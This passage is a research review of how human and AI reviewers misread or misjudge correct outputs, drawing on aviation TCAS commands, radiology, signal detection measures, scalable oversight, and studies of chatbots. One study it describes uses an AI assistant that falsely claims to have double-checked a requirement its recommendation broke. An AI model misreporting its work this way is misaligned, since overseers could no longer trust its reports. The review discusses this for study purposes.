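It is unclear how much of this was misreading. Agarwal and colleagues take no position on whether the radiologists combined the evidence badly or misunderstood the AI's predictions. A radiologist who read "60%" as the AI's confidence in its own work, rather than the patient's chance of disease, might produce the same pattern as one who understood the figure but distrusted it. Of the 104 radiologists who commented on the tool, only two seemed confused by it, but anyone confident in a misreading would have no reason to mention it.

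Disbelief probably explains part of the neglect. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports another experiment in which people gave AI advice too little weight. Its estimates suggest that they gave the advice more weight when they thought the AI was more accurate. To find out how much misreading contributed, a tester could show radiologists the AI's figure and ask how many of 100 such patients it implies are ill.

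### "Adjust vertical speed"

Sometimes an action does reveal a misreading. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which gives pilots a spoken command when another aircraft comes too close. One of its commands was "Adjust vertical speed, adjust". It always meant that the pilot should climb or descend more slowly, but some pilots climbed or descended faster.

*CP115 (LOLO) Evaluation Report* (Arino, Vallauri and colleagues, 2007) describes two flights, in 2003 and 2005, whose pilots were supposed to slow their climb to 1,000 feet a minute. Both instead increased their climb rate to more than 6,000 feet a minute. In the second case, the aircraft passed another at the same altitude, 1.6 nautical miles away.

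A pilot who distrusted the command or hadn't heard it would probably have carried on as before. Climbing faster makes sense if he thought the system was telling him to climb. A slip of the hand could also send an aircraft the wrong way, but slips should occur with every version of the command. Data from major European airlines showed that pilots did the opposite of what they were told almost exclusively when they had to reduce their vertical speed to 500, 1,000 or 2,000 feet a minute, and only with one type of display.

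The design of that display helps explain why. A green band marked the vertical speeds at which the pilot should fly. If he was climbing too fast, the band still lay among the climbing speeds, so it could look like an order to climb when he had to push the nose down. The spoken words didn't indicate which way to go.

This wording replaced an earlier version's "Reduce climb" and "Reduce descent", because pilots who missed the first word heard an order to climb or descend. The new wording removed the misleading words but still left the direction unclear.

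In French airspace in 2004 and 2005, 15 opposite responses took aircraft away from their assigned altitudes over 3.93 million flight hours, or about 3.8 per million. Arino and colleagues estimated from how close the aircraft came to each other that such a response had a 0.14% chance of ending in a collision. For Europe as a whole, this implied one collision every 15 years, five times the tolerable rate. A bulletin on the website of IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, mentions as many as 23 incorrect responses a year.

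The solution was to replace all four versions of the command, which had different target speeds, with "Level off, level off". The pilot now had to stop climbing or descending altogether. In a flight simulator, 18 of 19 airline pilots preferred the new command and one had no preference. During the same tests, a native English speaker who heard the old command while descending pushed the stick forward and descended faster, until his colleague warned him.

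Boeing opposed the change in comments published by EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency. Boeing blamed the display and said it knew of no similar problems on aircraft that showed the guidance on the main flight display. The airline data fit this explanation well, but the vague wording did nothing to correct a misleading display, so both probably contributed. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2012), a briefing for pilots on the new version, lists the opposite responses first among the problems that version was meant to solve.

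EUROCONTROL, the organisation that coordinates European air traffic, later checked how pilots responded to the new command. In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) examined a year of radar recordings covering more than nine million flight hours. They assessed compliance with 759 "Level off" commands that lasted at least eight seconds, using two methods that gave very different results.

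Their first method compared the aircraft's vertical speed after eight seconds with the speed the command required. It classed 315 responses, or 42%, as opposite. But an aircraft that was climbing fast and had begun to slow its climb could still be climbing after eight seconds, and the method counted it as going the wrong way. Among commands that lasted at least 16 seconds, only 11% of responses were still opposite after 16 seconds, because many of the pilots had been slow rather than mistaken.

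The second method allowed five seconds for the pilot to react and a realistic time for the aircraft to change speed. It counted a response as opposite only if the vertical speed had changed in the wrong direction. There was one such response in 759.

One case in nine million flight hours is about 0.1 per million, compared with 3.8 before the change. The two counts are not strictly comparable because they cover different airspace and come from different methods, but chance alone is very unlikely to explain such a large drop. Pilots' training and displays may also have improved, so the new command may not explain all of the drop.

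The second method is the better measure of misreading because it distinguishes wrong maneuvers from late ones, but it doesn't show why some pilots do nothing. Eight seconds after a "Climb" command, 35 of 148 pilots had shown no response. They might have misunderstood the command, seen the other aircraft and judged it harmless, or been slow. Michalski and Drozdowski did not study their reasons.

### Rejecting correct work

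When a reviewer rejects a lot of correct work, she may be bad at telling good work from bad, or she may just be hard to satisfy. Signal detection theory separates the two with a pair of numbers. The first, d′, measures how well she distinguishes wrong outputs from correct ones. Researchers call this sensitivity too, but it is not the share of misreadings that a check flags. The second is her decision criterion, c, which measures how much evidence of a problem she needs before she rejects something:

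d′ = z(share of wrong outputs rejected) − z(share of correct outputs rejected)

c = −½ × [z(share of wrong outputs rejected) + z(share of correct outputs rejected)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. One reviewer might reject 84% of wrong outputs and 16% of correct ones, which gives a d′ of about 2 and a c of 0. Another might reject 98% of wrong outputs and 50% of correct ones, which also gives a d′ of about 2, but a c of about −1. The second reviewer can tell wrong outputs from correct ones about as well as the first, but is much more inclined to reject both.

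The experts who checked the AI's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of the planted errors and disputed 10% of the correct outputs. These rates give a d′ of about 1.1 and a c of about 0.7, so the experts were biased toward accepting the outputs.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, used these measures to study whether a record of how an AI did its work changes an overseer's judgement. The overseers were five language models, not people. Each had to accept or reject an AI assistant's restaurant recommendations, given the customer's requirements and a set of reviews. Half the recommendations were correct and half broke one requirement. Some came with no record of the assistant's work, and others with a short or detailed account of its supposed checks. In the most elaborate version, the assistant claimed to have double-checked a particular requirement, even when the recommendation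 broke it. The researchers analysed 4,551 judgements.

An impressive record of careful checking did not make overseers miss errors, although the evidence of each error was always in plain view. They caught at least 99% of errors on average, with or without the record. But when the reviews did not say which restaurant they described, the share of correct recommendations that overseers rejected rose from 39% with no record to 60% with a detailed one. Sensitivity (d′) changed little, while the response criterion (c) moved from −0.94 to about −1.6.

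If the overseers reviewed 500 correct and 500 wrong recommendations with the detailed record, they would catch about 7 more errors but reject 105 more correct recommendations. The record would be worthwhile only if missing an error did at least 15 times as much harm as rejecting a correct recommendation.

Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B rejected 58% of correct recommendations with no record and 96% with the most elaborate one, while the rate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 rose only from 22% to 30%.

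Chen and colleagues had to read the overseers' stated reasons to find out why they rejected correct work. In about 60% of the wrong rejections of unlabelled evidence, the overseer wrote that it couldn't tell which restaurant a review described, which is closer to answering "cannot tell" than to misreading. When the researchers labelled each review with the restaurant's name, this complaint disappeared and wrong rejections became less common. Three of the five models still rejected more correct work as the record grew more elaborate, often because no review confirmed that a requirement had been met.

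Human reviewers might respond differently, and nobody gave them the same tasks to check. But a count of their rejections, even one split into d′ and c, would still not show whether a reviewer misunderstood the work or wanted more proof.

### Comparing reviewers with simple deference

A reviewer who accepts everything the AI suggests will score 100% on relative AI reliance, because she always adopts the AI's answer when it is right and she was wrong. She can do this without understanding any of the answers. Any score based on acceptance therefore needs to be compared with the score a reviewer would get by accepting everything.

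In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) make this comparison part of their advice for scalable oversight, the search for ways people can check AI systems more capable than themselves. They reanalysed data from a 2022 study by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which people helped by an AI answered difficult questions better than people or the AI did alone. That result seemed to show that people could get good answers out of a model by questioning it carefully.

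Recchia's team suggest a simpler explanation. People may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the AI's answer to the rest. Suppose someone knows the answers to 20 of 100 questions, and the AI gets 75% right, both overall and on the other 80. With this strategy, she gets 20 + 60 = 80 right, compared with the AI's 75, without evaluating any of its arguments. If the AI's accuracy rises to 98% on both, the same strategy gets 98.4 right, so her knowledge adds almost nothing.

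Recchia and colleagues report in the 2025 version of the paper that people in the earlier study were less likely to be right on factual questions when they exchanged more than one message with the model. This fits the simpler explanation, but people may also have talked longer about harder questions.

They then ran two experiments of their own. The first had 192 participants and used questions that GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time. Reading arguments for both possible answers helped people when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage. In the second, participants researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

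Comparing reviewers with deference, which means accepting every output, is most useful when some outputs are wrong, because a good reviewer can then do better than deference. No reviewer can do better than deference when every output is correct.

### Approving for the wrong reason

The main objection to behavioural proxies is that an approval looks the same whatever the reason for it. The heart-attack reviewer and a colleague who understood the report click the same button, perhaps after reading for the same time, so analysing their clicks cannot distinguish them. The pilots' misreadings showed in their behaviour because the wrong reading and the right one sent the aircraft in opposite directions.

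Supporters of behavioural measures can reply that reviewers usually act on an output after approving it. If the two doctors each run a clinic with 2,000 such patients, the first will plan for 500 fewer heart attacks over ten years and the second for 20. The first may also write "one in four" in a letter to a patient. A tester can find the misreading in these plans and letters without questioning either doctor.

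Judging reviewers by what they do works best when the action depends on the point they might misread and on little else. A letter that gives a number is good evidence of how the reviewer understood that number. A prescription is much weaker evidence, because a doctor who correctly understands that the drug helps 1 patient in 100 may still think it worth taking.

Later evidence can also be scarce. In the study of lung scans, only 1,375 of 35,896 patients (3.8%) had another scan within 30 days, and they may have been unusually ill. Where a radiologist had diagnosed a clot and the AI had found none, both found no clot in 54% of the later scans. The first diagnosis might have been wrong, or treatment might have dissolved the clot.

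An employer could get the evidence sooner by making the approval include an action that shows how the reviewer understood the output. For example, before signing off the drug report, she might have to enter the number of heart attacks the clinic should expect to prevent. She would have a practical reason to get it right, and an entry of 500 would expose her mistake before she advised any patients. But the entry would then be a comprehension probe as well as a record of what she did.

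## Whether reviewers can tell that they have misread

Read-back, teach-back and comprehension probes all take a reviewer's time, and records of what she does are hard to interpret. Asking her whether she understood the report would be much easier.

Researchers who study explanations of AI often ask people to rate their own understanding. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), participants rated how well they understood the steps an AI agent had taken, on a scale from −3 to +3. The Explanation Satisfaction Scale is a longer questionnaire with seven statements to rate. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that many researchers use this scale although nobody has properly shown that it measures what it is supposed to.

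Asking reviewers to rate how well they understood an output takes a few seconds and needs no answer key, and the same question works for any output. People also often know when they haven't understood, as the Kansas City pilots did when they asked controllers to repeat something.

Ratings can help to compare formats too. In the 2023 experiment by Xuan and colleagues, participants rated the decision surface and the feature-importance chart as easier to understand than the counterfactual sentence and the model itself. They also understood the contents of those two formats best, so the ratings alone would have shown which formats people struggled to read.

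A higher self-rating doesn't always mean better understanding. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) reports that 128 people rated their understanding of charts about AI decisions roughly 0.35 points higher when the charts came with a language model's explanation. Their trust rose by about 0.26 points. They may have understood the charts better, or the fluent text may have made them feel that they did.

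### The illusion of explanatory depth

Most people think they know how a zipper works until they have to explain it. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002.

*Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their method. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They rated how well they understood 48 things, such as a zipper or a can opener, and then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of them worked. They also answered a question about the mechanism and read an expert's explanation. When they rated their understanding again, their ratings were lower.

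Part of the reason may be that people mistake knowing the names of the parts for knowing how the parts work together. A reviewer who knows the term "relative risk reduction" could therefore think she understands the heart-attack report when she doesn't. She may also mistake other people's knowledge for her own. Wilson's *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth* describes an experiment in which people rated their understanding of a made-up phenomenon higher when they heard that scientists understood it and that the explanation was easy to find. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts that easy access to AI will make such illusions more common.

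Regression to the mean explains little of the fall in ratings. Extreme scores tend to move towards the average when people repeat a test, but this raises low ratings as well as lowering high ones, and here the average fell.

Explaining one thing lowers people's ratings of how well they understand other things. Meyers et al. (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that people who had tried to explain a zipper also said they knew less about how snow forms. Wilson found that ratings fell even further for devices that people had not explained than for those they had. If a reviewer explains ten reports and then lowers her ratings, she may have become more modest in general, so the new ratings won't necessarily show which report she misread.

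It is also unclear how far the illusion extends to reading a report. Rozenblit and Keil found little or no drop for facts, procedures and stories, and much of what AI reports contain is facts.

When people try to explain how a zipper works, they run out of things to say, which exposes the gap in their understanding. The heart-attack reviewer, however, could write a complete and fluent explanation based on her belief that the drug spares 25 patients in 100. Writing it would give her no reason to lower her rating unless she happened to compare her figure with the 4% starting risk.

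### Loan predictions and plates of food

*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations of AI produce the same illusion. Participants saw a table of loan requests, each with an AI's estimate of the risk that the borrower would miss a payment. Red and blue shading showed which facts about the borrower had raised or lowered the estimate.

Forty people took part while a moderator watched by video, and 107 took part alone online. At several stages, they rated their understanding of the AI on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant they thought they knew the relative importance of each fact about the borrower.

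| Stage | Mean rating, moderated | Mean rating, online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without shading | Not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the shaded table | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing an explanation | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After answering eight test questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The online participants rated themselves 4.33 on average before they had seen any explanation. Neither writing their own explanation nor taking the test changed their ratings much. Their ratings fell significantly only when they learned their test scores, which averaged 2.66 out of 8, when guessing would have given about 1.9. The moderated participants lowered their ratings as soon as they had written an explanation, perhaps because they put more effort into it. They spent 11 minutes writing, compared with 7 for the online group.

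Chromik and colleagues also recorded people's confidence in each test answer. The online participants were more confident on average than the moderated ones, although they did slightly worse.

These questions were about how the AI would treat other borrowers, so the study is better evidence that people overestimate how well they know a model than that they misread its outputs.

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020), participants used a simulated AI's advice to decide whether plates of food contained more than a certain percentage of fat. Sometimes the AI listed the ingredients it had recognised, and sometimes it showed four similar dishes. After each plate, participants rated how well they understood the advice.

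The 65 people who saw both kinds of explanation said they understood them about equally well. But when the AI was wrong, they answered correctly 63% of the time if it showed similar dishes and only 48% of the time if it listed ingredients. Most of them still trusted and preferred the AI that listed ingredients. Buçinca and colleagues repeated the experiment and got the same main results.

When the AI was right, people did about equally well with the ingredients (81%) and the dishes (78%). The study is often relevant to arguments about catching errors, but for correct outputs it found no difference in performance that the ratings could have failed to reflect.

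### Felt and tested understanding in 2026

Baer and colleagues come closer to the question of correct outputs, because some of their participants saw only accurate explanations. They showed 200 people wavy lines that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes, with the part that determined the class highlighted. A peak in that part meant class A and a valley meant class B. People practised on 20 lines, learning the AI's answer after each, then predicted its answers for 20 more without feedback. Afterwards they described the pattern they thought the AI used and rated the explanations.

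The highlighting was always in the right place for 51 of the participants. They predicted 69% of the AI's answers correctly, where guessing would give 50%, though some did very well and others did no better than chance. Of these participants, 59% said they understood, but only 27% (14 people) could name the pattern. Another 31 named a wrong pattern, such as the overall trend of the line, and six named none.

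Even if all 14 people who named the pattern were among the 30 or so who said they understood, more than half of those 30 were mistaken or could not say what the pattern was. Flagging everyone who gave a low rating would have caught at most 21 of the 37 people who couldn't name the pattern, a sensitivity of at most 57%. Some of the 37 may have understood the pattern without being able to put it into words, but most described something else.

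People's ratings correlated with how well they predicted the AI's answers only when the highlighting was fully accurate. That correlation is somewhat encouraging for using ratings on correct outputs. However, participants had just completed 20 practice rounds with feedback on whether they were right, so they may have been remembering their scores. A reviewer who approves reports rarely gets such feedback. The lack of correlation in the other groups is also less striking because almost everyone in the two worst groups was close to guessing, which left little variation in performance to correlate with ratings.

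Xuan and colleagues built a chatbot that points out unsound inferences and tested it on 316 people, who judged what a chart about a credit decision could and could not show. Without the chatbot, participants recognised 28.7% of out-of-scope questions about a feature-importance chart and 16.4% of those about the curves. Participants who had practised with the full chatbot recognised 65.7% and 60.6%. Yet the groups did not differ significantly in how easy they said the charts were to understand.

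An organisation that collected only those ratings would have concluded that the chatbot made no difference. But the participants were rating the charts, which were the same with or without the chatbot.

Asking whether a chart was sufficiently detailed worked better in one case. When a more limited version of the chatbot explained what the feature-importance chart left out, without offering another chart, people were less inclined to call the chart sufficiently detailed. The same did not happen with the curves, so this is only weak evidence that asking what is missing works better than asking whether something is clear.

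People also overrate their own work when an AI helps them. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) summarises a study by Fernandes and colleagues in which AI assistance raised people's scores by about three points, while they overestimated their scores by about four. They were judging how well they had done a task, and they could have misjudged their performance even if they had read every output correctly.

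### Scoring confidence

A general question such as "Did you understand the report?" lets the reviewer decide what understanding means. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people asked how a device works may answer an easier question, such as whether they can use it. The reviewer in the heart-attack example may likewise judge whether she could follow the sentences.

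Asking about one point at a time is better. For example, the tester asks how many heart attacks the drug would prevent among 1,000 patients, and the reviewer types a number and says how sure she is, from 0% to 100%. After many questions, the tester can compare her confidence when she was right with her confidence when she was wrong.

The simplest check compares reviewers' average confidence with the share of questions they answer correctly. If the two match, the reviewers look well calibrated, that is, as confident as they should be. But the two can match even when confidence is useless for finding misreadings. Suppose two groups of reviewers each answer 100 questions and get 80 right, rating their confidence in each answer as either 90% or 70%.

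| | 90% sure | 70% sure | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Group A**, 80 right answers | 40 | 40 | 80% |
| **Group A**, 20 wrong answers | 10 | 10 | 80% |
| **Group B**, 80 right answers | 48 | 32 | 82% |
| **Group B**, 20 wrong answers | 2 | 18 | 72% |

Both groups are 80% confident overall and 80% right. But if the tester rechecks the 50 answers each group was less sure of, she will find 10 of group A's 20 misreadings, as many as she would expect from 50 answers picked at random, and 18 of group B's.

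A standard measure of this difference is the AUC, or area under the curve. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Ties count as half:

AUC = P(right answer has higher confidence) + ½ × P(confidence is equal)

For group A this is 0.25 + ½ × 0.50 = 0.50, so confidence gives no information about who misread. For group B it is 0.54 + ½ × 0.42 = 0.75, where a perfect score is 1.

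Someone can have a perfect AUC and still be badly calibrated. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) gives the example of a person who is 99% confident in every wrong answer. If she is 100% confident in every right answer, her confidence separates the two perfectly. A tester who knew this could recheck every answer below 100%. The tester couldn't do anything similar with group A, whose confidence is the same whether they are right or wrong.

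The tester should calculate the AUC for each reviewer separately. Suppose one reviewer always says 90% and gets 95 of 100 questions right, while another always says 70% and gets 65 right. Their pooled answers have an AUC of about 0.73, although neither can tell which of her own answers are wrong. Separate scores need a lot of questions, however, because a reviewer who misreads 12% of the time will give only about six wrong answers in 50.

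An AUC below 0.5 is also possible, and would mean that people tend to be more confident in their misreadings than in their correct readings. Xuan and colleagues' 2023 experiment suggests this for two kinds of explanation, because the people misled by an out-of-scope statement were more confident than those who weren't. Rechecking the least confident answers to such questions would mostly waste time on people who had understood.

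### The misreadings that feel clear

Self-report is good at finding difficulties that the reviewer notices. She will probably say so if she doesn't know a term, can't find the period the figures cover or can no longer follow a long report. She may also explain what confused her, which a wrong answer to a probe does not reveal.

Asking reviewers whether an output was clear and how sure they are works much less well when their misreading makes sense to them. The heart-attack reviewer would call the report clear and say she was sure of her figure. The people who read the most important features off a credit chart also had an answer, so they had no reason to report a problem.

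Reviewers who know the subject probably notice their own misreadings more often. A cardiologist who noticed that her reading of a report was impossible might well mark the report as confusing, while someone with less experience could make the same mistake and rate it as clear. If so, the misreadings that don't show up in ratings will be most common among the reviewers least able to correct them.

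A company that rewrote only the sentences with low ratings would therefore fix the jargon and leave the "25%" unchanged. Low ratings are worth following up, but the tester should also put her questions to reviewers who say everything was clear.

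## How often people misread correct output from language models

To measure how often people misread correct output from a language model, a researcher has to check that the output is correct, have people read it, and ask them what they took it to mean. Experiments with language models usually skip at least one of these steps, so their error rates mix misreading with disbelief, forgetting, and mistakes by the model.

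### Medical advice from chatbots

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine that they had certain symptoms, such as a sudden severe headache, then to choose what to do and name every condition they considered relevant. Three doctors had written the ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Most participants used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, usually a search engine.

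When the researchers gave the models the full scenario, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. When participants described the symptoms themselves, the models named one in only 65.7% to 73.2% of conversations. Fewer than 34.5% of these participants' final answers contained a relevant condition, a lower rate than the control group's.

Part of the loss happened because participants told the models too little. The researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that the first message in 16 of them left out important information. In seven of those, the participant supplied more symptoms later.

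The rest of the loss happened between the chatbot's reply and the participant's answer, and the published figures put a lower limit on it. In 1,000 conversations with GPT-4o, the model would name a relevant condition in 657, and at most 345 final answers would contain one. Even if all 345 came from those 657 conversations, the other 312 lost the condition, which is 47%. In general,

share lost ≥ (conversations with a relevant condition − final answers with one) / conversations with a relevant condition

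This gives 49% for Llama 3 and 53% for Command R+. The true shares are probably higher, because some participants will have named a relevant condition that the model never mentioned.

The models in the study suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were right, so participants often had to pick the right condition from a list that also contained wrong ones. Someone who picked one suggestion at random would have been right about a third of the time, roughly as often as the participants were. A participant who dropped the right suggestion may have understood the advice but chosen badly, so the study doesn't support the conclusion that people misread about half of the good medical advice they get from chatbots.

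The researchers also asked participants which conditions they themselves considered relevant, not which ones the chatbot had suggested, so a participant who understood a suggestion but didn't believe it had no reason to list it.

A second question asking participants what the chatbot had suggested would have let the researchers distinguish misreading from disbelief. To calculate a misreading rate, they would also have to count only conversations in which all the model's suggestions were correct.

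The experiment ran from August to October 2024, and all three models are now badly out of date. Nobody appears to have repeated it with newer ones, so the 47% to 53% range may not hold for current chatbots. A current model would probably make fewer wrong suggestions and ask about missing symptoms more often, which should reduce both losses. However, Bean and colleagues think it is unclear whether better models would lead to better answers from users.

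### Following a model's reasoning

Many language models write reasoning text, a series of steps that comes before the answer. Reviewers may read it to learn how the model reached its conclusion. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether people can tell which earlier steps a later step depended on.

They used simple school maths problems that both of their models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, solved correctly. To find the dependencies, they treated each sentence as a step and worked as follows:

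1. They picked a target sentence and deleted one earlier sentence, leaving everything else in place.
2. They had the model write the target sentence again, with settings that removed any randomness.
3. Another language model rated how similar the old and new sentences were in meaning, from 0 to 10.
4. A rating of 2 or less meant that the target depended on the deleted sentence, and a rating of 8 or more meant that it did not. They left out the cases in between.

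Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions. Each question showed the text up to the target sentence and marked four earlier sentences, one of which the target depended on. As a hint, it also showed how the target would begin if that earlier sentence were missing.

Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. Corrected for guessing, their score was about 5%. Nobody scored above 48%, and neither a scientific background nor spending longer on a question helped. On half of the questions, at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, but that choice was right only about 40% of the time.

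People scored 37.8% on DeepSeek's texts and 20.9% on Qwen's, which is worse than guessing. Something in Qwen's texts seems to have led them to the wrong sentences.

Levy and colleagues conclude that people systematically misinterpret reasoning texts, but their test concerns how the model used its text, which can be quite different from what the text says. In their example, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." One of the four options restates the problem, including the 60 metres. Another says only "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." This is the right answer because deleting it made the model write something else. A participant who chose the restatement would be wrong about how the model used its text, even though she had correctly seen where the text mentions the 60 metres.

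The method also misses dependencies on information that appears twice. The original problem also gives the 60-metre figure, so the model could still find it there after the researchers deleted the sentence that repeated it.

*ReasoningFlow* (2026) also supports this distinction between what a text means and how the model uses it. It compares the links expressed in a reasoning text, such as one step supporting another, with causal links measured by hiding one step from the model and seeing how its predictions for a later step change. The two sets of links did not match, so someone who understood the text perfectly could still do badly on Levy's test.

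*Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) reports that models choosing a move in a game wrote at length about what might happen several moves later, but deleting those passages barely changed the moves they chose. A reviewer could correctly see that the text discusses later moves, yet wrongly conclude that looking ahead determined the model's choice.

That conclusion would be a misreading. For someone who has only the text, the right answer to "Which sentence did the model depend on?" is usually "cannot tell". Levy and colleagues did not offer that option, and they told participants that exactly one of the four sentences was right. Their 29% result therefore shows that people can't extract this information from the text, but it doesn't show how many would have believed they could.

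Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, studied a task closer to a reviewer's ordinary work. Fifty people recruited in university classes read GPT-5's solutions to arithmetic, logic and general knowledge problems, presented in six formats. The researchers had planted an error in some of the solutions, and participants had to say whether each solution contained an error and, if so, where.

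Participants wrongly reported an error in 7.7% of the correct solutions written as plain step-by-step reasoning, and in 20.8% of those that split the problem into smaller problems. These percentages are consistent with two false alarms in 26 judgements and five in 24, so the difference between the formats could easily be chance.

The misreading rate could be higher or lower than either figure, because readers can misread a step without reporting an error, and some false alarms have causes other than misreading.

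Lim and colleagues also asked readers which step led most directly to the answer. Agreement was low, between 0.11 and 0.37 on a scale similar to kappa. The researchers did not mark the choices right or wrong because they found correctness hard to define for this question. If every solution has a single most direct step, many readers must have picked the wrong one, but the question may instead have been ambiguous.

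### Programmers who worked with AI

Programmers are among the people most likely to approve AI output they only partly understand. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks using Trio, a Python library for running several jobs at once. None had used Trio before. Half, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant based on GPT-4o. Afterwards, everyone took a 27-point quiz without AI.

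Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports that the group with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%. The paper reports a gap of 4.15 quiz points, which is closer to 15 percentage points than to 17. The difference is large either way, but its exact size is uncertain because each group had only 26 people.

The AI's code was probably mostly correct. Shen and Tamkin report that the assistant could write complete, correct code for both tasks if asked, and everyone with the assistant finished the second task, while four people without it did not. But this doesn't show that every reply it gave during the experiment was correct. Only 16 of the 25 participants with usable screen recordings had it write any code, and most also asked it to explain things.

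The quiz tested knowledge of the library, not understanding of the code the assistant had written. People who had seen no AI code still lost a third of the marks, so a wrong answer often meant only that someone hadn't learned a concept. The questions closest to a test of misreading asked what a piece of code does, and the gap between people with and without AI was smallest on those questions. It was largest on questions about finding errors. Shen and Tamkin suggest that both groups had read similar amounts of code, but that the people without AI had run into more errors and learned from fixing them.

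How people used the assistant may matter more than whether they had it. The four participants who just pasted in its code averaged 39%, while the two who had it write the code and then asked questions about it averaged 86%. These groups are far too small to trust, and more curious programmers may have chosen to ask more questions. But *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a larger, 211-person experiment by Contractor and Reyes in which access to an assistant *raised* scores on a later test taken without it. The gains were concentrated among those who had asked it to explain concepts.

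*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) asked students to recall a line from the code they had just submitted. Among students who had worked with AI, 48% recalled a line accurately and 24% could not recall any, compared with 85% and 4% of those who had worked without it. This tests memory rather than misreading, and some of the students who recalled nothing may never have read the code they submitted.

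Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies also give some idea of how often people would let a model take a comprehension check for them. In the first, 35% of participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, 25% did so despite a warning, and people used it for the quiz as well as the coding. Shen and Tamkin then switched recruitment platforms and checked screen recordings. Reviewers who sign for their work have more to lose than paid online participants, but they also have more reason to save time if they have a hundred outputs to approve.

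### Simplified texts and medical summaries

Tests of AI-written summaries come closer to measuring misreading, because researchers ask readers about the content. *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest such test. Google's Gemini simplified 31 difficult passages on subjects such as medicine, law and finance, and 4,563 people answered multiple-choice questions. Readers of the original passages got 44.3% right, and readers of the simplified ones got 48.2%. The improvement was much larger for biomedical papers, at 14.6 percentage points.

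More than half of the answers about the simplified passages were wrong, but some of these errors may not be misreadings. The researchers wrote the questions from the original passages without seeing the simplified versions, so a simplified passage might not contain the answer. Writing the questions this way did make the comparison fair, since nobody could tailor them to Gemini's wording.

Guidroz and colleagues tried to prevent this while developing the system. They used another Gemini model to break each original into claims and check whether the simplified version had lost, added or distorted any. They used the results to guide the instructions they gave the simplifying model, but the check did not establish that the 31 passages people later read were accurate.

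Forgetting explains only a modest part of the errors, because people who could look back at the text scored at most about nine points higher than people who couldn't. Carelessness may explain more. In an earlier pilot where people answered in their own words, many answers were too short to be useful, possibly because participants wanted to finish quickly.

Google has published the passages, the simplified versions and the questions, so someone could check each simplified passage by hand and discard the questions it doesn't answer. Wrong answers to the remaining questions, from people who could see the text, would be much better evidence of misreading.

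Chan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RELAY*, worked with 50 people who had no medical training. Each read three expert-written summaries of health research. For three other studies, they asked a chatbot based on GPT-5.2 questions, and it then wrote each of them a personal summary. People understood more in the chatbot part, but they always did it second, so practice may have helped. Asking the questions may also have taught them as much as reading the summary.

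The model wrote each summary for a single reader as it was needed, so nobody could verify it beforehand. Chan and colleagues assessed accuracy separately and warn that personalised summaries can contain invented claims. They sensibly kept accuracy apart from readers' ratings of how faithful a summary seemed, since the readers could not know whether it was faithful. Comparing comprehension scores only for summaries that passed an accuracy check would give something close to a misreading rate for this group. The participants were probably better than average at reading such material, since all of them correctly answered a question about risk reduction.

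Not every study finds that AI summaries help. *Human–AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (Al-Refai, Colunga Reyes and colleagues, 2025) describes work by Etkin and colleagues in which skilled readers understood AI summaries less accurately than the original texts. Etkin's team thought the summaries might have left out important details. If so, the readers may have understood the summaries correctly and still known less about the originals.

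### Simulated readers

Testing people is slow and expensive, so researchers sometimes use a language model in place of human readers. Bean and colleagues checked how well this works by repeating their experiment with GPT-4o as the patient. They ran 300 conversations, instructing the model to use only the symptoms in the scenario and to avoid medical terms.

The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, while the real participants did so less than 34.5% of the time. The simulations were also a poor guide to which scenarios people found difficult. The two sets of scores were unrelated for naming conditions and only weakly related for choosing a course of action. If simulated patients did ten points better at choosing a course of action in one scenario than in another, people did only about two to three points better.

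The simulated patients were also too alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right course of action or all ten chose the wrong one. Real people given the same scenario disagreed with one another.

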